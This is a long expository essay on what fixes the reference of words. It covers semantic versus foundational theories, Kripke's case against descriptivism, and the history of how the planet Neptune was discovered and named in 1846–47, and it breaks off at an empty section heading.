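# What fixes the reference of words: causal, historical, social and psychological theories of meaning

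## Two questions about meaning

Philosophers of language ask both what a word or sentence means and what makes it mean that. A semantic theory answers the first question by assigning a meaning to each expression of a language. A foundational theory of meaning, which many philosophers call a metasemantic theory, answers the second by identifying the facts that give expressions those meanings. Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing, kind or property it stands for. For example, "Neptune" refers to the planet Neptune, and any semantic theory of English has to include this fact. Nothing about the letters of the word connects them with the planet. Astronomers made that connection in 1846, and a foundational theory has to explain what it was about them, or about the people who have used the word since, that made it a name of that planet.

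In *General Semantics*, the philosopher David Lewis (1970) distinguished two topics. The first is the description of possible languages, which he treated as abstract systems that pair symbols with aspects of the world. The second is the description of the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language of a particular person or population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. An abstract language in Lewis's sense is a function from strings of sounds or marks to meanings. One such function pairs "Neptune" with the planet, another with Mars, and a third with the Roman god of the sea. All of them exist in whatever way mathematical functions exist, but English speakers use only one of them to talk about the solar system, and something about those speakers must explain why.

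David Kaplan drew the same distinction with an example from Pig Latin, the children's game of moving the start of an English word to its end and adding "ay". In a passage reproduced in García-Carpintero's *Foundational Semantics I*, Kaplan wrote that it is a semantic fact about Pig Latin that "ohsnay" means snow, while the reason why it means snow is a historical or sociological fact. Anyone can give the reason, which is that players took the English word "snow" and applied the rule of the game. Speakers know of no older word or rule that would explain the meaning of "snow" itself in this way. Robert Stalnaker calls the two enterprises descriptive and foundational semantics. Descriptive semantics assigns values to expressions and explains how the value of a complex expression depends on the values of its parts. It leaves open what about people's practice makes this assignment the right one.

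### A small semantic theory

Lewis held that descriptive work on meaning must at least cover truth conditions, the ways the world would have to be for a sentence to be true. Some linguists of the 1960s interpreted sentences by translating them into a notation of "semantic markers". Lewis objected that a person could know this translation of an English sentence, just as they could know a Latin one, without knowing the sentence's truth conditions, and so without knowing the first thing about its meaning. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," he concluded. Because truth conditions concern the world, a theory that gives them has to connect words with things other than words.

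For "Neptune is a planet", three clauses are enough. They follow the pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses for sentences about Barack Obama:

1. "Neptune" refers to Neptune.
2. "is a planet" refers to the function *f* such that, for any object *x*, *f*(*x*) = true if *x* is a planet, and *f*(*x*) = false otherwise.
3. A sentence that consists of a name followed by a predicate has the value that the predicate's function yields for the name's object.

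By clauses 1 and 3, the value of the sentence is *f*(Neptune). By clause 2, *f*(Neptune) = true exactly when Neptune is a planet. So "Neptune is a planet" is true if and only if Neptune is a planet. The result looks empty only because the theory uses English to describe English. A theory of the same form for "Neptun ist ein Planet" would tell a reader who has no German something worth knowing. The method also extends. "And" gets a function from two truth values to one, and an adverb gets a function that turns one predicate's function into another's. Gottlob Frege gave the reason for building meanings up in this way: people understand sentences they have never heard before, and they could hardly do so unless the meaning of the whole came from the meanings of the parts. (Donald Davidson later used theories of this form to interpret speakers whose language is unknown.)

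If we change clause 1 so that "Neptune" refers to Mars and keep the other two clauses, the result is a legitimate abstract language. "Neptune is a planet" is still true in it, because Mars is also a planet. This language isn't English, but the original three clauses don't explain why English speakers use that version rather than this one, because clause 1 pairs the name with a planet and gives no reason for the pairing.

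Moore (2022), in *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, distinguishes compositional semantics, which explains how the contributions of simple expressions combine into truth conditions, from basic metasemantics, which explains how simple expressions came by those contributions. In the small theory above, clause 3 combines the contributions, while clauses 1 and 2 still need explaining. Explaining words before sentences is natural for names, though some philosophers reverse the order. Lewis's own account of the second topic starts with whole sentences and the beliefs that speakers express by uttering them, and only then turns to words.

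### Reference, content and possible worlds

Clause 1 gives only the name's bearer, which is too little for some purposes. Venus has two old names, "Hesperus" for the body people saw in the evening and "Phosphorus" for the body they saw in the morning. It took astronomy to establish that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true, whereas "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial. The two sentences would mean the same thing if the meaning of a name were only its reference.

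Reports of belief make the difficulty sharper. Under a logical rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* calls identity elimination, if *a* is *b*, whatever holds of *a* holds of *b*, so one name may replace the other. The rule seems to fail after "believes that". Someone may believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening and deny that Phosphorus is. Predicates raise the same problem, as an example from Quine shows. Suppose that the animals with hearts ("cordates") are exactly the animals with kidneys ("renates"). The two words then have the same function in a theory like the one above, yet someone can believe that all cordates are cordates and have no opinion about kidneys.

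Philosophers therefore add a second layer, content. The content of a sentence, thought or internal state is what it represents as being so, and the content of a part is what that part contributes to the content of the whole. To find out what a content is, Lewis asked what a meaning does and then looked for something that does it. The meaning of a sentence determines whether it is true in each possible state of affairs, and the meaning of a name determines what, if anything, it names in each. A possible world is a state of affairs with every detail settled. The content of an expression is then a function from possible worlds to references, which Lewis, following Rudolf Carnap, called an intension. (Lewis's functions also take the speaker, time and place as inputs, since words such as "I" and "today" depend on them.) The content of "Neptune is a planet" is in effect the set of worlds in which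 Neptune is a planet. "Cordate" and "renate" differ in content, since some possible worlds contain animals with hearts but no kidneys.

A name is what Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* compares "Anand" with "the 15th world chess champion". In the actual world, both pick out Viswanathan Anand. In a world where Boris Gelfand won the 2007 championship tournament, the description picks out Gelfand, but the name still picks out Anand. Similarly, "Neptune" is rigid and "the eighth planet from the Sun" is not, which is why it makes sense to say that Neptune might have been the ninth planet.

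However, rigidity brings back the problem about Venus. If both names pick out Venus in every world where it exists, no possible world makes "Hesperus is Phosphorus" false, and the sentence's intension cannot explain why it is informative. Lewis had already conceded that intensions are not yet meanings, because all tautologies have the same one. Philosophers in Frege's tradition respond with finer-grained contents, which include both the object and a way of thinking of it. Stalnaker, in *Assertion Revisited*, keeps the coarse-grained contents and explains the informativeness in another way, which bears directly on foundational theories.

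Suppose Daniels tells O'Leary that Hesperus is Phosphorus. O'Leary learns something, so the remark must exclude a possibility he had left open. It can't be a world in which Venus is distinct from itself. It is a world in which one body appears in the evening and has come to be called "Hesperus", and a different body appears in the morning and has come to be called "Phosphorus". That world differs from ours in its astronomy and also in what the words mean. Call the actual world *i* and the world O'Leary has in mind *j*. The sentence then has these truth values:

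| | Judged by the facts in *i* | Judged by the facts in *j* |
|---|---|---|
| With the meaning it has in *i* | true | true |
| With the meaning it has in *j* | false | false |

Each row holds the meaning fixed, and the truth value doesn't vary within a row because the names are rigid. The diagonal from top left to bottom right represents what O'Leary learns. The sentence is true in *i* as people use it there and false in *j* as people use it there, and he now knows that he doesn't live in *j*. In Stalnaker's account, the facts affect the truth of an utterance in two ways, by determining what the speaker has said and by determining whether it is true. "Neptune is a planet" might have been false because Neptune had ended up as a moon of something larger, or because astronomers had given the name to a moon. A foundational theory explains how the facts determine what a speaker has said.

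Externalism holds that some of the facts that fix reference lie outside the speaker's head, such as which planet stands in the right causal relation to her use of a name. If externalism is correct, two speakers could match in everything internal to them and still refer to different things. Stalnaker remarks that externalist theories make it especially obvious that words might have meant something else, but that everyone has to accept this and explain which facts are responsible. Externalism is distinct from rigidity, which concerns what a name picks out in other possible situations, given the meaning it has in ours. A philosopher could hold that a description in the speaker's mind selected the planet and that the name refers to it rigidly.

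Philosophers sometimes disagree about where the border between semantics and its foundations lies. Kaplan and Stalnaker treat the history that links a present use of a name to its first use as foundational, and not as part of the name's meaning. García-Carpintero points out that on other views this history is part of the meaning, for instance if "Neptune" means something like "the thing at the origin of this use of 'Neptune'". Such views still leave open the foundational question of why English speakers use the word with that meaning and not another.

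### What a foundational theory has to deliver

A foundational theory has to yield the referents that words have according to semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Seth Yalcin the worry that natural-language semantics may not yet be advanced enough to show clearly which facts need a foundation. This worry is serious for words like "might" or "good". It is less serious for proper names, since hardly anyone disputes what "Neptune" refers to, so names are a good place to test foundational theories. Such tests still assume that meanings relate words to the world. Some linguists and philosophers hold instead that meanings are instructions for building mental representations, and on that view the foundational task might reduce to listing the representations a speaker tends to build.

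Speakers are often ignorant or wrong about the things they name, and a theory of reference has to allow for this. A child who knows only that Neptune is "some planet or other" can still ask how far away it is. An observer who sees a faint star through a telescope and says "That's Neptune" has said something false. But if the name referred to whatever she is disposed to apply it to, the star would be one of the things it refers to, and her statement would be true.

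In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) draws a general condition from Kripke's work on Wittgenstein. If "horse" means horse, it applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, and incorrectly to cows anywhere. Any property proposed to give a word its meaning must therefore be one from which we can read off the word's correct use. Kripke argued that a speaker's dispositions don't meet this condition, because they are finite in number while a word's correct applications are endless, and because they show at most what she will do, not what she should do. Boghossian warns that whether every dispositional theory fails is a much more complicated question.

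Words also change their meanings. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but modern astronomers do not. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. In each case, people may have corrected a mistake about planets or begun to use the word for a different class of things. A foundational theory should let us tell which, so it must allow new facts about use to displace old ones and indicate roughly how much has to change before they do.

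Finally, the account must not presuppose what it sets out to explain. It would not help to say that "Neptune" refers to Neptune because English speakers use it to mean Neptune. The harder cases involve thought. Many philosophers hold that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and beliefs, but intentions and beliefs are themselves about things. Boghossian explains the problem by assuming that people think in an inner system of symbols. If further thoughts give those symbols their meaning, the same question arises for those thoughts, and so on without end.

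It is less clear how strict this requirement should be. *Semantic Supervenience* (Gasparri 2021) quotes Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who denied that it could be a brute fact that "dog" means dog and not proton. They allowed the underlying facts to be irreducibly about thought or knowledge, as long as they were not facts about meaning. By that standard, explaining word meaning through the contents of thoughts is not circular, but a philosopher who wants to explain all representation in other terms must still explain how thoughts get their contents.

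### Whether there is an account to find

Some philosophers think the search is misguided. Primitivism about meaning is the view that words have meanings but that there is no informative, systematic account of the facts that give them those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Johnston (1988) as an example. Primitivism is easy to confuse with the sceptical conclusion that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic finds no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life that could constitute what she means, and infers that there is no such thing as her meaning one thing rather than another. Boghossian surveys the same failures and draws the milder conclusion that facts about meaning exist but do not reduce to facts of another kind. Scepticism is very hard to accept, since it also undermines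 the sentences that state it. Boghossian's position avoids this problem, but it rests on the failure of the reductions proposed so far, and a better one could still appear.

*Meaning, Use and Modality* (2012), a blog post, claims that nothing explains why "Schnee" refers to snow in a given language. Suppose a language is, as Lewis holds, a function from words to meanings. Then a function that paired "Schnee" with something else would be a different language, and there is nothing to explain about why this one pairs it with snow. The foundational question becomes why people in Vienna speak that language. This version is better because it makes clear that the thing to explain is a fact about people.

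Most philosophers believe that facts about meaning depend on other facts, at least in the sense that no two possible worlds could differ only in what words mean. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor (2012) challenged this with thought experiments adapted from debates about consciousness, where some philosophers claim to conceive of a physical duplicate of our world with different experiences in it. Gasparri replies that the adaptation fails, and starts with a simple case, a world supposedly just like ours except that "blue" means red and "red" means blue. Asked to write down the colour of a blue mug, Rebecca writes "blue" in our world and "red" in the other. The ink on the paper differs, so the worlds differ in more than meaning. This reply works because Rebecca's choice of word makes a physical difference, and Gasparri grants that subtler cases need further argument. Even if he is right about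 all of them, a modest primitivism remains possible, on which meaning might depend on the rest of the world in a way too irregular for any theory to capture.

*Semantic primitivism and normativity* defines primitivism as the doctrine that facts about meaning are irreducibly semantic, and objects that no version can account for the normative and practical sides of meaning while remaining non-reductive. A word's meaning bears on how speakers ought to use it, which would be mysterious if facts about meaning had no connection to anything else about speakers. Moore tries to keep what is right in primitivism while still explaining reference. He drops the demand for a single analysis of reference in non-semantic terms and allows different relations to explain the reference of different words. On this view, a philosopher can explain why "Neptune" refers to Neptune without a formula that covers every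 word.

Theories of what fixes a word's reference can draw on four main kinds of fact. Causal facts include Neptune's effects on the people who observed it. Historical facts include the naming in 1846 and the passage of the name from speaker to speaker. Social facts include a community's conventions and the way ordinary speakers rely on astronomers. Psychological facts include the descriptions, intentions and thoughts that speakers associate with the name. Few theories use only one kind, and some treat all four as evidence for the best overall interpretation of what speakers say and think.

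## How the planet Neptune got its name

Letters, almanacs and newspapers from 1846 and 1847 record in unusual detail the facts that could have made "Neptune" the name of a planet. Historians know which calculations led astronomers to look for the planet, which night two of them identified it, and when the name first appeared in print. They can also trace the quarrel over its name, which lasted into the summer of 1847.

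### The irregular motion of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus by chance in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it as a star at least seventeen times, beginning in 1690, so astronomers soon had more than a century of positions from which to calculate an orbit, but they could not find one that fit them all. Krajnović (2016) explains in *The contrivance of Neptune* that an orbit based on the observations since 1781 did not match the older ones, and vice versa. The error grew towards 1800, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s.

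Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observations for the discrepancies. Others suggested that a comet had struck Uranus, that some medium was slowing it down or that it had a massive moon. None of these ideas fitted the data, so either gravity worked differently that far from the Sun or an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In the 1820s, the Königsberg astronomer Friedrich Bessel tried changing the theory of gravity. Krajnović (2021), in *That star is not on the map*, describes Bessel's theory that Saturn attracts Uranus as if Saturn's mass were different from the mass with which it attracts the Sun. The mass needed to explain Uranus's motion did not fit Saturn's effect on Jupiter, and Bessel gave the theory up. He later came to believe in the unseen planet.

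Two mathematicians tried to work out where the planet was. Urbain Le Verrier presented his results to the French Academy of Sciences in three papers between November 1845 and August 1846. John Couch Adams, in Cambridge, had begun earlier but published nothing on the subject until November 1846, and historians dispute how good his first predictions were. Both men faced the difficulty that a heavy, distant planet disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter, nearer one. They therefore started from an assumed distance, which they took from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern that fitted the known planets:

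*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here *a* is a planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance. The rule gives 19.6 for *n* = 6, close to Uranus's true distance, and 38.8 for *n* = 7. They then adjusted the hypothetical planet's orbit and mass until its pull accounted for the errors.

In *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024) used a computer to simulate the motion of Uranus back from 2024 to 1800, with and without each of the other giant planets. Neptune shifted Uranus less than Jupiter or Saturn did, so Le Verrier and Adams had to find Neptune's effect in what remained after subtracting the effects of Jupiter and Saturn.

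### The sighting in Berlin

On 18 September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, and asked him to look for the planet. In the letter he gave an orbit, a mass and a position, and predicted that a good telescope would show a small disc. He described the object as "a new Planet, thus far unknown" and did not name it.

The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle began the search that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They looked for a disc for about an hour and found nothing. D'Arrest then remembered that the observatory had a new chart of that part of the sky, not yet sent to other observatories. Galle called out the stars he saw and d'Arrest checked them against the chart, until Galle described one that was not on it. It was just over one degree from the place Le Verrier had predicted. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would, and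 on 25 September Galle wrote to tell Le Verrier that his planet existed.

Other people had already seen Neptune but had taken it for a star. Galileo recorded it in 1613, Michel Lalande in Paris on 8 and 10 May 1795, and Johann Lamont in Munich in October 1845 and twice in September 1846. James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, recorded it on 4 and 12 August 1846 while he was searching for the predicted planet. To test his method, he compared his star lists from different nights, but he stopped at number 39, and Neptune was number 49. Lalande's two positions didn't agree because the planet had moved, and they are marked as doubtful in the record.

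Light from Neptune had therefore reached several astronomers, who recorded it in their notebooks, before the planet had a name. Galle and d'Arrest saw the same point of light, but they recognised it as a planet because they had a better chart and a reason to compare it with the sky.

### The rival names

In his letter of 25 September, Galle suggested the name "Janus" because the Roman god's two faces would mark the planet's place at the frontier of the solar system. Kollerstrom (2009), in *The Naming of Neptune*, traces the name "Neptune" to two Paris newspapers of 30 September, to which Le Verrier had given the news of the discovery. On 1 October Le Verrier proposed it in letters to Galle, to the British Astronomer Royal George Airy and to Wilhelm Struve, the director of the Pulkovo Observatory near St Petersburg. He told Galle that "Janus" would imply that this was the last planet, which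 nobody had reason to believe. He also wrote that the Bureau des Longitudes, which published the French astronomical almanac, had decided on "Neptune", with a trident as the symbol. In fact, the Bureau had not met, and it later disowned the decision.

Henry Holland, an English physician, was visiting the Berlin Observatory when the letter arrived. The observatory's director, Johann Encke, had just told Holland that he had thought of calling the planet "Vulcan". Encke read the letter aloud and exclaimed, "So lass den Namen Neptun sein" ("So let the name be Neptune"). Holland compared the scene favourably with a royal baptism. Kripke later used the word "baptism" for the event in which someone first attaches a name to its bearer.

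The ceremony in Berlin did not settle the planet's name. On 5 October François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory, told the Academy of Sciences that Le Verrier had given him the right to choose the name, and vowed to call the planet only by Le Verrier's name. On 17 October a London weekly, *The Athenaeum*, printed a letter from Challis and Adams that proposed "Oceanus". William Herschel's son John suggested "Minerva", "Demogorgon" and later "Hyperion".

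Le Verrier turned against the name "Neptune". In November he wrote to a German colleague that he had never proposed it and had come to find it "detestable". He also promised to call Uranus "Herschel" from then on, which would have set a precedent for naming his own planet after him. He used "Herschel" on the title page of his new memoir but kept "Uranus" throughout the text.

Almanac publishers needed a name for the planet. Encke and Struve argued for "Neptune" in papers published in February 1847, because the other planets had names from mythology. Struve added that it would be unfair to Adams to name the planet after Le Verrier alone. Both said they would give up "Neptune" if general opinion came to favour another name. Airy, who had at first objected to "Neptune", adopted it on 28 February. The Bureau des Longitudes did the same that summer, explaining that the name had by then prevailed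 among astronomers.

Kollerstrom treats Airy's decision as the turning point and thinks "Neptune" won because the alternatives were too partisan, though nobody much liked it. Krajnović gives more credit to Encke and Struve. Encke had appealed to the authority of the Bureau, so Le Verrier's false statement about who had chosen the name probably helped it succeed.

### The predicted planet and the real one

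Le Verrier and Adams were right about the planet's direction in the sky but wrong about much else. The orbits in this table come from Krajnović's 2016 article and the masses from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019). An orbit with an eccentricity of 0 is a perfect circle.

| | Le Verrier's prediction | Adams's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
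| Eccentricity of the orbit | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Time to orbit the Sun (years) | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | about 36 | about 50 | about 17 |

Astronomers found the errors within months. In October 1846 William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton, whose motion allowed them to calculate the planet's mass. Sears Cook Walker, of the US Naval Observatory, worked out roughly where Neptune must have been in earlier decades and searched old catalogues for a star that was no longer there. He found one that Lalande had recorded on 10 May 1795. With positions half a century apart, he could calculate the orbit properly, and in February 1847 he announced that it was almost circular.

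The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce confirmed this result. *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) reports what he told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences: Neptune was not the planet that the calculations had told astronomers to look for, and Galle had found it by "a happy accident". Part of his argument was that the two planets would disturb Uranus differently, because Le Verrier's would have completed about two orbits for every five of Uranus's 84-year orbits, whereas Neptune completes about one for every two. Peirce at first concluded that Neptune was not responsible for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. After calculating Neptune's mass from Triton's motion, he accepted that it was, but he still denied that it was the planet Le Verrier had described.

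Many Europeans were indignant, and Edward Everett, the president of Harvard, asked Peirce to suppress such an improbable result. Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was even more improbable. Le Verrier conceded in 1848 that he had placed Neptune "a little too far" away and made it "a little too big" (translated from the French quoted in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, 2017). But he pointed out that his theory gave good positions for the planet over the 65 years for which there were observations.

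Krajnović thinks Peirce was only partly right. The predicted orbits were larger and less circular than Neptune's, but they came closest to its real orbit around the time of the discovery, when Le Verrier's planet would have been about 33 AU from the Sun and Adams's about 32. They came close because an orbit had to pass near the real one in those decades to account for the motion of Uranus. But the data left a lot of room for error. Krajnović draws on a 1990 analysis by Lai and colleagues, which separates Neptune's direct pull from the difference between the orbit astronomers had assumed for Uranus and the orbit it would have had without Neptune. Each effect would have shifted Uranus by about 500 arcseconds, but in the early 1800s they nearly cancelled out, and astronomers saw a shift of only 50 to 100.

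Whether Neptune was "the planet Le Verrier predicted" thus depends on which part of the prediction we use. It is the planet that disturbed Uranus, but no planet has the orbit and mass he gave in his letter. If "Neptune" had meant "the planet that fits Le Verrier's calculations", Peirce would have contradicted himself by saying that Neptune was not that planet. His opponents thought he was wrong, but they understood him to be talking about the object that Galle had seen.

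### Vulcan

Le Verrier used the same reasoning a second time. The point in Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. To explain this, Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. In 1859 an amateur astronomer named Lescarbault announced that he had seen such a planet. The press soon called it "Vulcan", the name that Encke had once considered for Neptune, but nobody ever saw it again.

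Vulcan does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's motion without an extra planet. Explaining that motion required changing the law of gravity, which had been the wrong solution for Uranus.

The cases of Neptune and Vulcan looked very similar to astronomers. In each, Le Verrier inferred a planet from the irregular motion of another, someone reported seeing it, and people began to use a name for it. Nothing in the astronomers' state of mind distinguished "Neptune", which refers to a planet, from "Vulcan", which refers to nothing. Names that refer to nothing are a problem for several theories of reference.

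### Kripke's example

In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke used Neptune as an example of a name whose reference someone fixes by a description rather than by pointing. Kripke said that if Le Verrier "indeed gave the name 'Neptune' to the planet before it was ever seen", he used the name to refer to whichever planet caused certain discrepancies in other planets' orbits. Le Verrier would then have known, merely from having introduced the name, that if any planet caused the discrepancies, Neptune did.

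The evidence suggests that Le Verrier did not name the planet before it was seen. His letter of 18 September has no name in it, Galle proposed "Janus" a week later, and "Neptune" first appeared in print seven days after the sighting. Le Verrier could have used the name privately before then, but nothing in these records indicates that he did. Kripke's point still holds, since it requires only that someone could name an unseen object by describing it. By 1 October, Le Verrier could think of the planet both as the cause of Uranus's irregular motion and as the object Galle had found, while Galle and Encke had seen it for themselves. A theory of what fixed the reference of "Neptune" has to choose among these facts or explain how they fixed it together.

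Kripke adds that people sometimes fix a name's reference with a description that turns out to be false. His example is "Phosphorus", which people introduced as a name for the "morning star", although it is a planet. He suggests that in such cases a more cautious description actually fixes the reference. For Neptune this might be "the planet that disturbs Uranus", which leaves out the mistaken orbit and mass. Astronomers who used the name late in 1846 still referred to Neptune, even if they believed everything in Le Verrier's letter, and a theory of reference has to explain why his mistakes did not prevent this.

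A theory of reference also has to explain why "Neptune" became the planet's name rather than "Janus" or "Oceanus". Readers of *The Athenaeum* knew which planet Challis and Adams wanted to call "Oceanus", so the name did not fail because people couldn't identify the planet. Most people who talk about Neptune today have never heard of Le Verrier or the irregular motion of Uranus. Even someone who thinks Neptune is closer to the Sun than Saturn must be referring to Neptune, because that is the planet they are mistaken about.

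## Descriptions in speakers' minds fix reference

Descriptivism is the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. On this view, "Neptune" refers to Neptune because speakers have in mind something like "the eighth planet from the Sun", and only Neptune fits. Most philosophers of language held some form of descriptivism until about 1970. Kripke did more than anyone to change that, but in *Naming and Necessity* he praised the view's "marvelous internal coherence" and admitted it had taken him some time to give it up.

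### The case for descriptions

People can name things they have never come across. Speaks (2007) remarks in *A guide to Kripke's attack on descriptivism* that nobody flew to Venus and put a label on it, and nobody alive can point to Napoleon. But a speaker asked whom she means by "Napoleon" can answer that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo. Only one man fits both descriptions, so they are enough to single him out. John Stuart Mill held that a name has a bearer but no descriptive meaning, and he seems to have had no account of how a name gets attached to someone the speaker can't point to.

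Descriptivism also explains why two names for the same thing can mean different things to us. If "Hesperus" is short for "the body we see there in the evening" and "Phosphorus" is short for "the body we see there in the morning", then "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses a fact that astronomers had to discover.

A third point in favour of descriptivism is that it can account for names without bearers. "Vulcan does not exist" is meaningful and true, which is hard to explain if a name's meaning is just its bearer. For a descriptivist, the sentence denies that any planet inside Mercury's orbit causes the irregularities in Mercury's motion. Descriptivism also explains how astronomers could use "Neptune" and "Vulcan" in the same way, since they had a description for each, although only the one for "Neptune" fitted anything.

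### One description or a cluster

The simplest version, in which each name goes with one description, is usually traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Frege noted that one person might understand "Aristotle" as "Plato's disciple and the teacher of Alexander the Great" and another as "the Stagirite teacher of Alexander the Great". He thought such differences were tolerable in everyday language as long as the name still referred to the same person. Russell held that ordinary names abbreviate descriptions and that the only genuine names are perhaps words like "this" and "that". Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, lists several scholars who doubt that Frege was a descriptivist in this sense, though many later philosophers who thought they were following him certainly were.

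If "Aristotle" simply meant "the teacher of Alexander", it would be a tautology that Aristotle taught Alexander. But historians could discover that he didn't. John Searle (1958) therefore proposed that a name goes with a loose cluster of descriptions, and that its bearer has to fit enough of them. Kripke compared this to a vote. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the properties a speaker believes Aristotle to have, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of each. If we take "enough" to mean more than half of the total weight, the name refers to the one object *y* for which

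Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ(*y*) > ½ Σ *w*ᵢ

where φᵢ(*y*) is 1 if *y* has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If no object passes, or more than one does, the name refers to nothing.

In a cluster theory, what a name refers to depends heavily on how the properties are weighted. Most of the properties that Le Verrier ascribed to the new planet did not fit Neptune, so if they all counted equally, the name would not refer to Neptune. A cluster theorist has to give most of the weight to the properties Le Verrier got right, and needs a reason other than that it gives the correct answer.

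### Giving a meaning and fixing a reference

Kripke distinguished using a description to give a name's meaning from using it only to fix the name's reference, and illustrated the difference with the metre. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a time *t*₀. She uses the description to pick out a length, and "one metre" then stands for that length even when she talks about situations in which the stick is longer. She can therefore say without contradiction that S would have been longer than a metre at *t*₀ if someone had heated it, so "one metre" is not short for "the length of S at *t*₀".

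Soames (2023), in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, calls the two resulting views strong and weak descriptivism. According to strong descriptivism, the description gives the name's meaning, so in each possible world the name refers to whatever fits the description there. According to weak descriptivism, the description only determines what the name refers to in the actual world, and the name then refers to that same thing in every world.

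Weak descriptivism is easier to defend but explains less. If the description isn't part of what "Vulcan" means, then "Vulcan does not exist" doesn't mean that nothing fits the description, and we need another explanation of why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative. Raatikainen concludes that only the strong version is well motivated, since these puzzles were the main reason for introducing descriptions.

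### Kripke's three arguments

The modal argument turns on what names and descriptions pick out in other possible worlds. In the case of Neptune, it runs as follows:

1. "Neptune" picks out Neptune in every possible world in which it picks out anything.
2. In some possible world a different planet disturbs Uranus, and "the planet that disturbs Uranus" picks out that planet.
3. Expressions with the same meaning pick out the same thing in every possible world.
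4. So "Neptune" does not mean "the planet that disturbs Uranus".

The same reasoning applies to any non-rigid description and to clusters of descriptions. Searle said that Aristotle must have at least one of the properties people commonly attribute to him. Kripke replied that Aristotle could have gone into none of the fields he is known for and still been Aristotle. Weak descriptivism is unaffected because it treats names as rigid.

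The epistemic argument is about what speakers can know a priori, without evidence from experience. Its main example is Kurt Gödel, whom many people know only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

1. If "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" gives the meaning of "Gödel" or fixes its reference for a speaker, she can know a priori that Gödel, if he existed, proved it.
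2. She cannot know this a priori.
3. So the description neither gives the meaning of "Gödel" nor fixes its reference for her.

Kripke had no doubt that Gödel proved the theorem, but his reasons were historical. Speaks leaves open whether this argument affects weak descriptivism as well as strong. It does if Soames is right about what the weak view implies. If "the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" fixes the reference of "Gödel" for a speaker, she should know just from knowing the language that if "Gödel existed" is true, so is "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". An ordinary speaker doesn't know this from the language alone.

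The semantic argument asks directly whether names refer to the things that fit speakers' descriptions.

1. If descriptivism is true, a speaker's name refers to an object if and only if that object alone fits the description she associates with the name.
2. A speaker who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman, although many other people fit the description.
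3. A speaker whose description of Gödel fits someone else instead still refers to Gödel.
4. So descriptivism is false.

Kripke supported premise 3 with a story. In it, a man named Schmidt proved the theorem, but his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Descriptivism implies that people in the story who know Gödel only as the author of the proof are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they are not.

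Surveys have found that not everyone shares this judgment, but Kripke also gave a real example. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and Peano credited him in a footnote that almost everyone has ignored. If "Peano" referred to whoever discovered the axioms, "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true, but it is a common mistake about Peano.

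This is the most damaging of the three arguments because it applies to both strong and weak descriptivism, and to clusters of descriptions as well as single ones. If a speaker's only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb, she has no other descriptions to outweigh it. However, Kripke's examples mostly concern a person's famous deeds, so a descriptivist can look for other kinds of description.

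### Adding "actually"

Alvin Plantinga noticed that a descriptivist can avoid the modal argument by making the description rigid. In every possible world, "the planet that actually disturbs Uranus" picks out the planet that disturbs Uranus in the actual world.

Soames objects that this gives the wrong results for beliefs. Suppose that in a different possible world, Galle believes that Neptune is cold. This only requires him to believe something about Neptune. But if "Neptune" meant "the planet that actually disturbs Uranus", he would also need a belief about our world, which for him is only one of countless ways things might have been. David Kaplan's operator "dthat" avoids this objection by turning a description into a term that contributes only the object it picks out. But then "Hesperus is Phosphorus" means only that Venus is Venus, and descriptivism no longer solves the puzzle about the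 two names.

Neither device helps with the semantic argument. Adding "actually" to "a physicist or something" doesn't make the phrase single out Feynman, and adding it to a false description doesn't make the description true.

### Descriptions that mention the name

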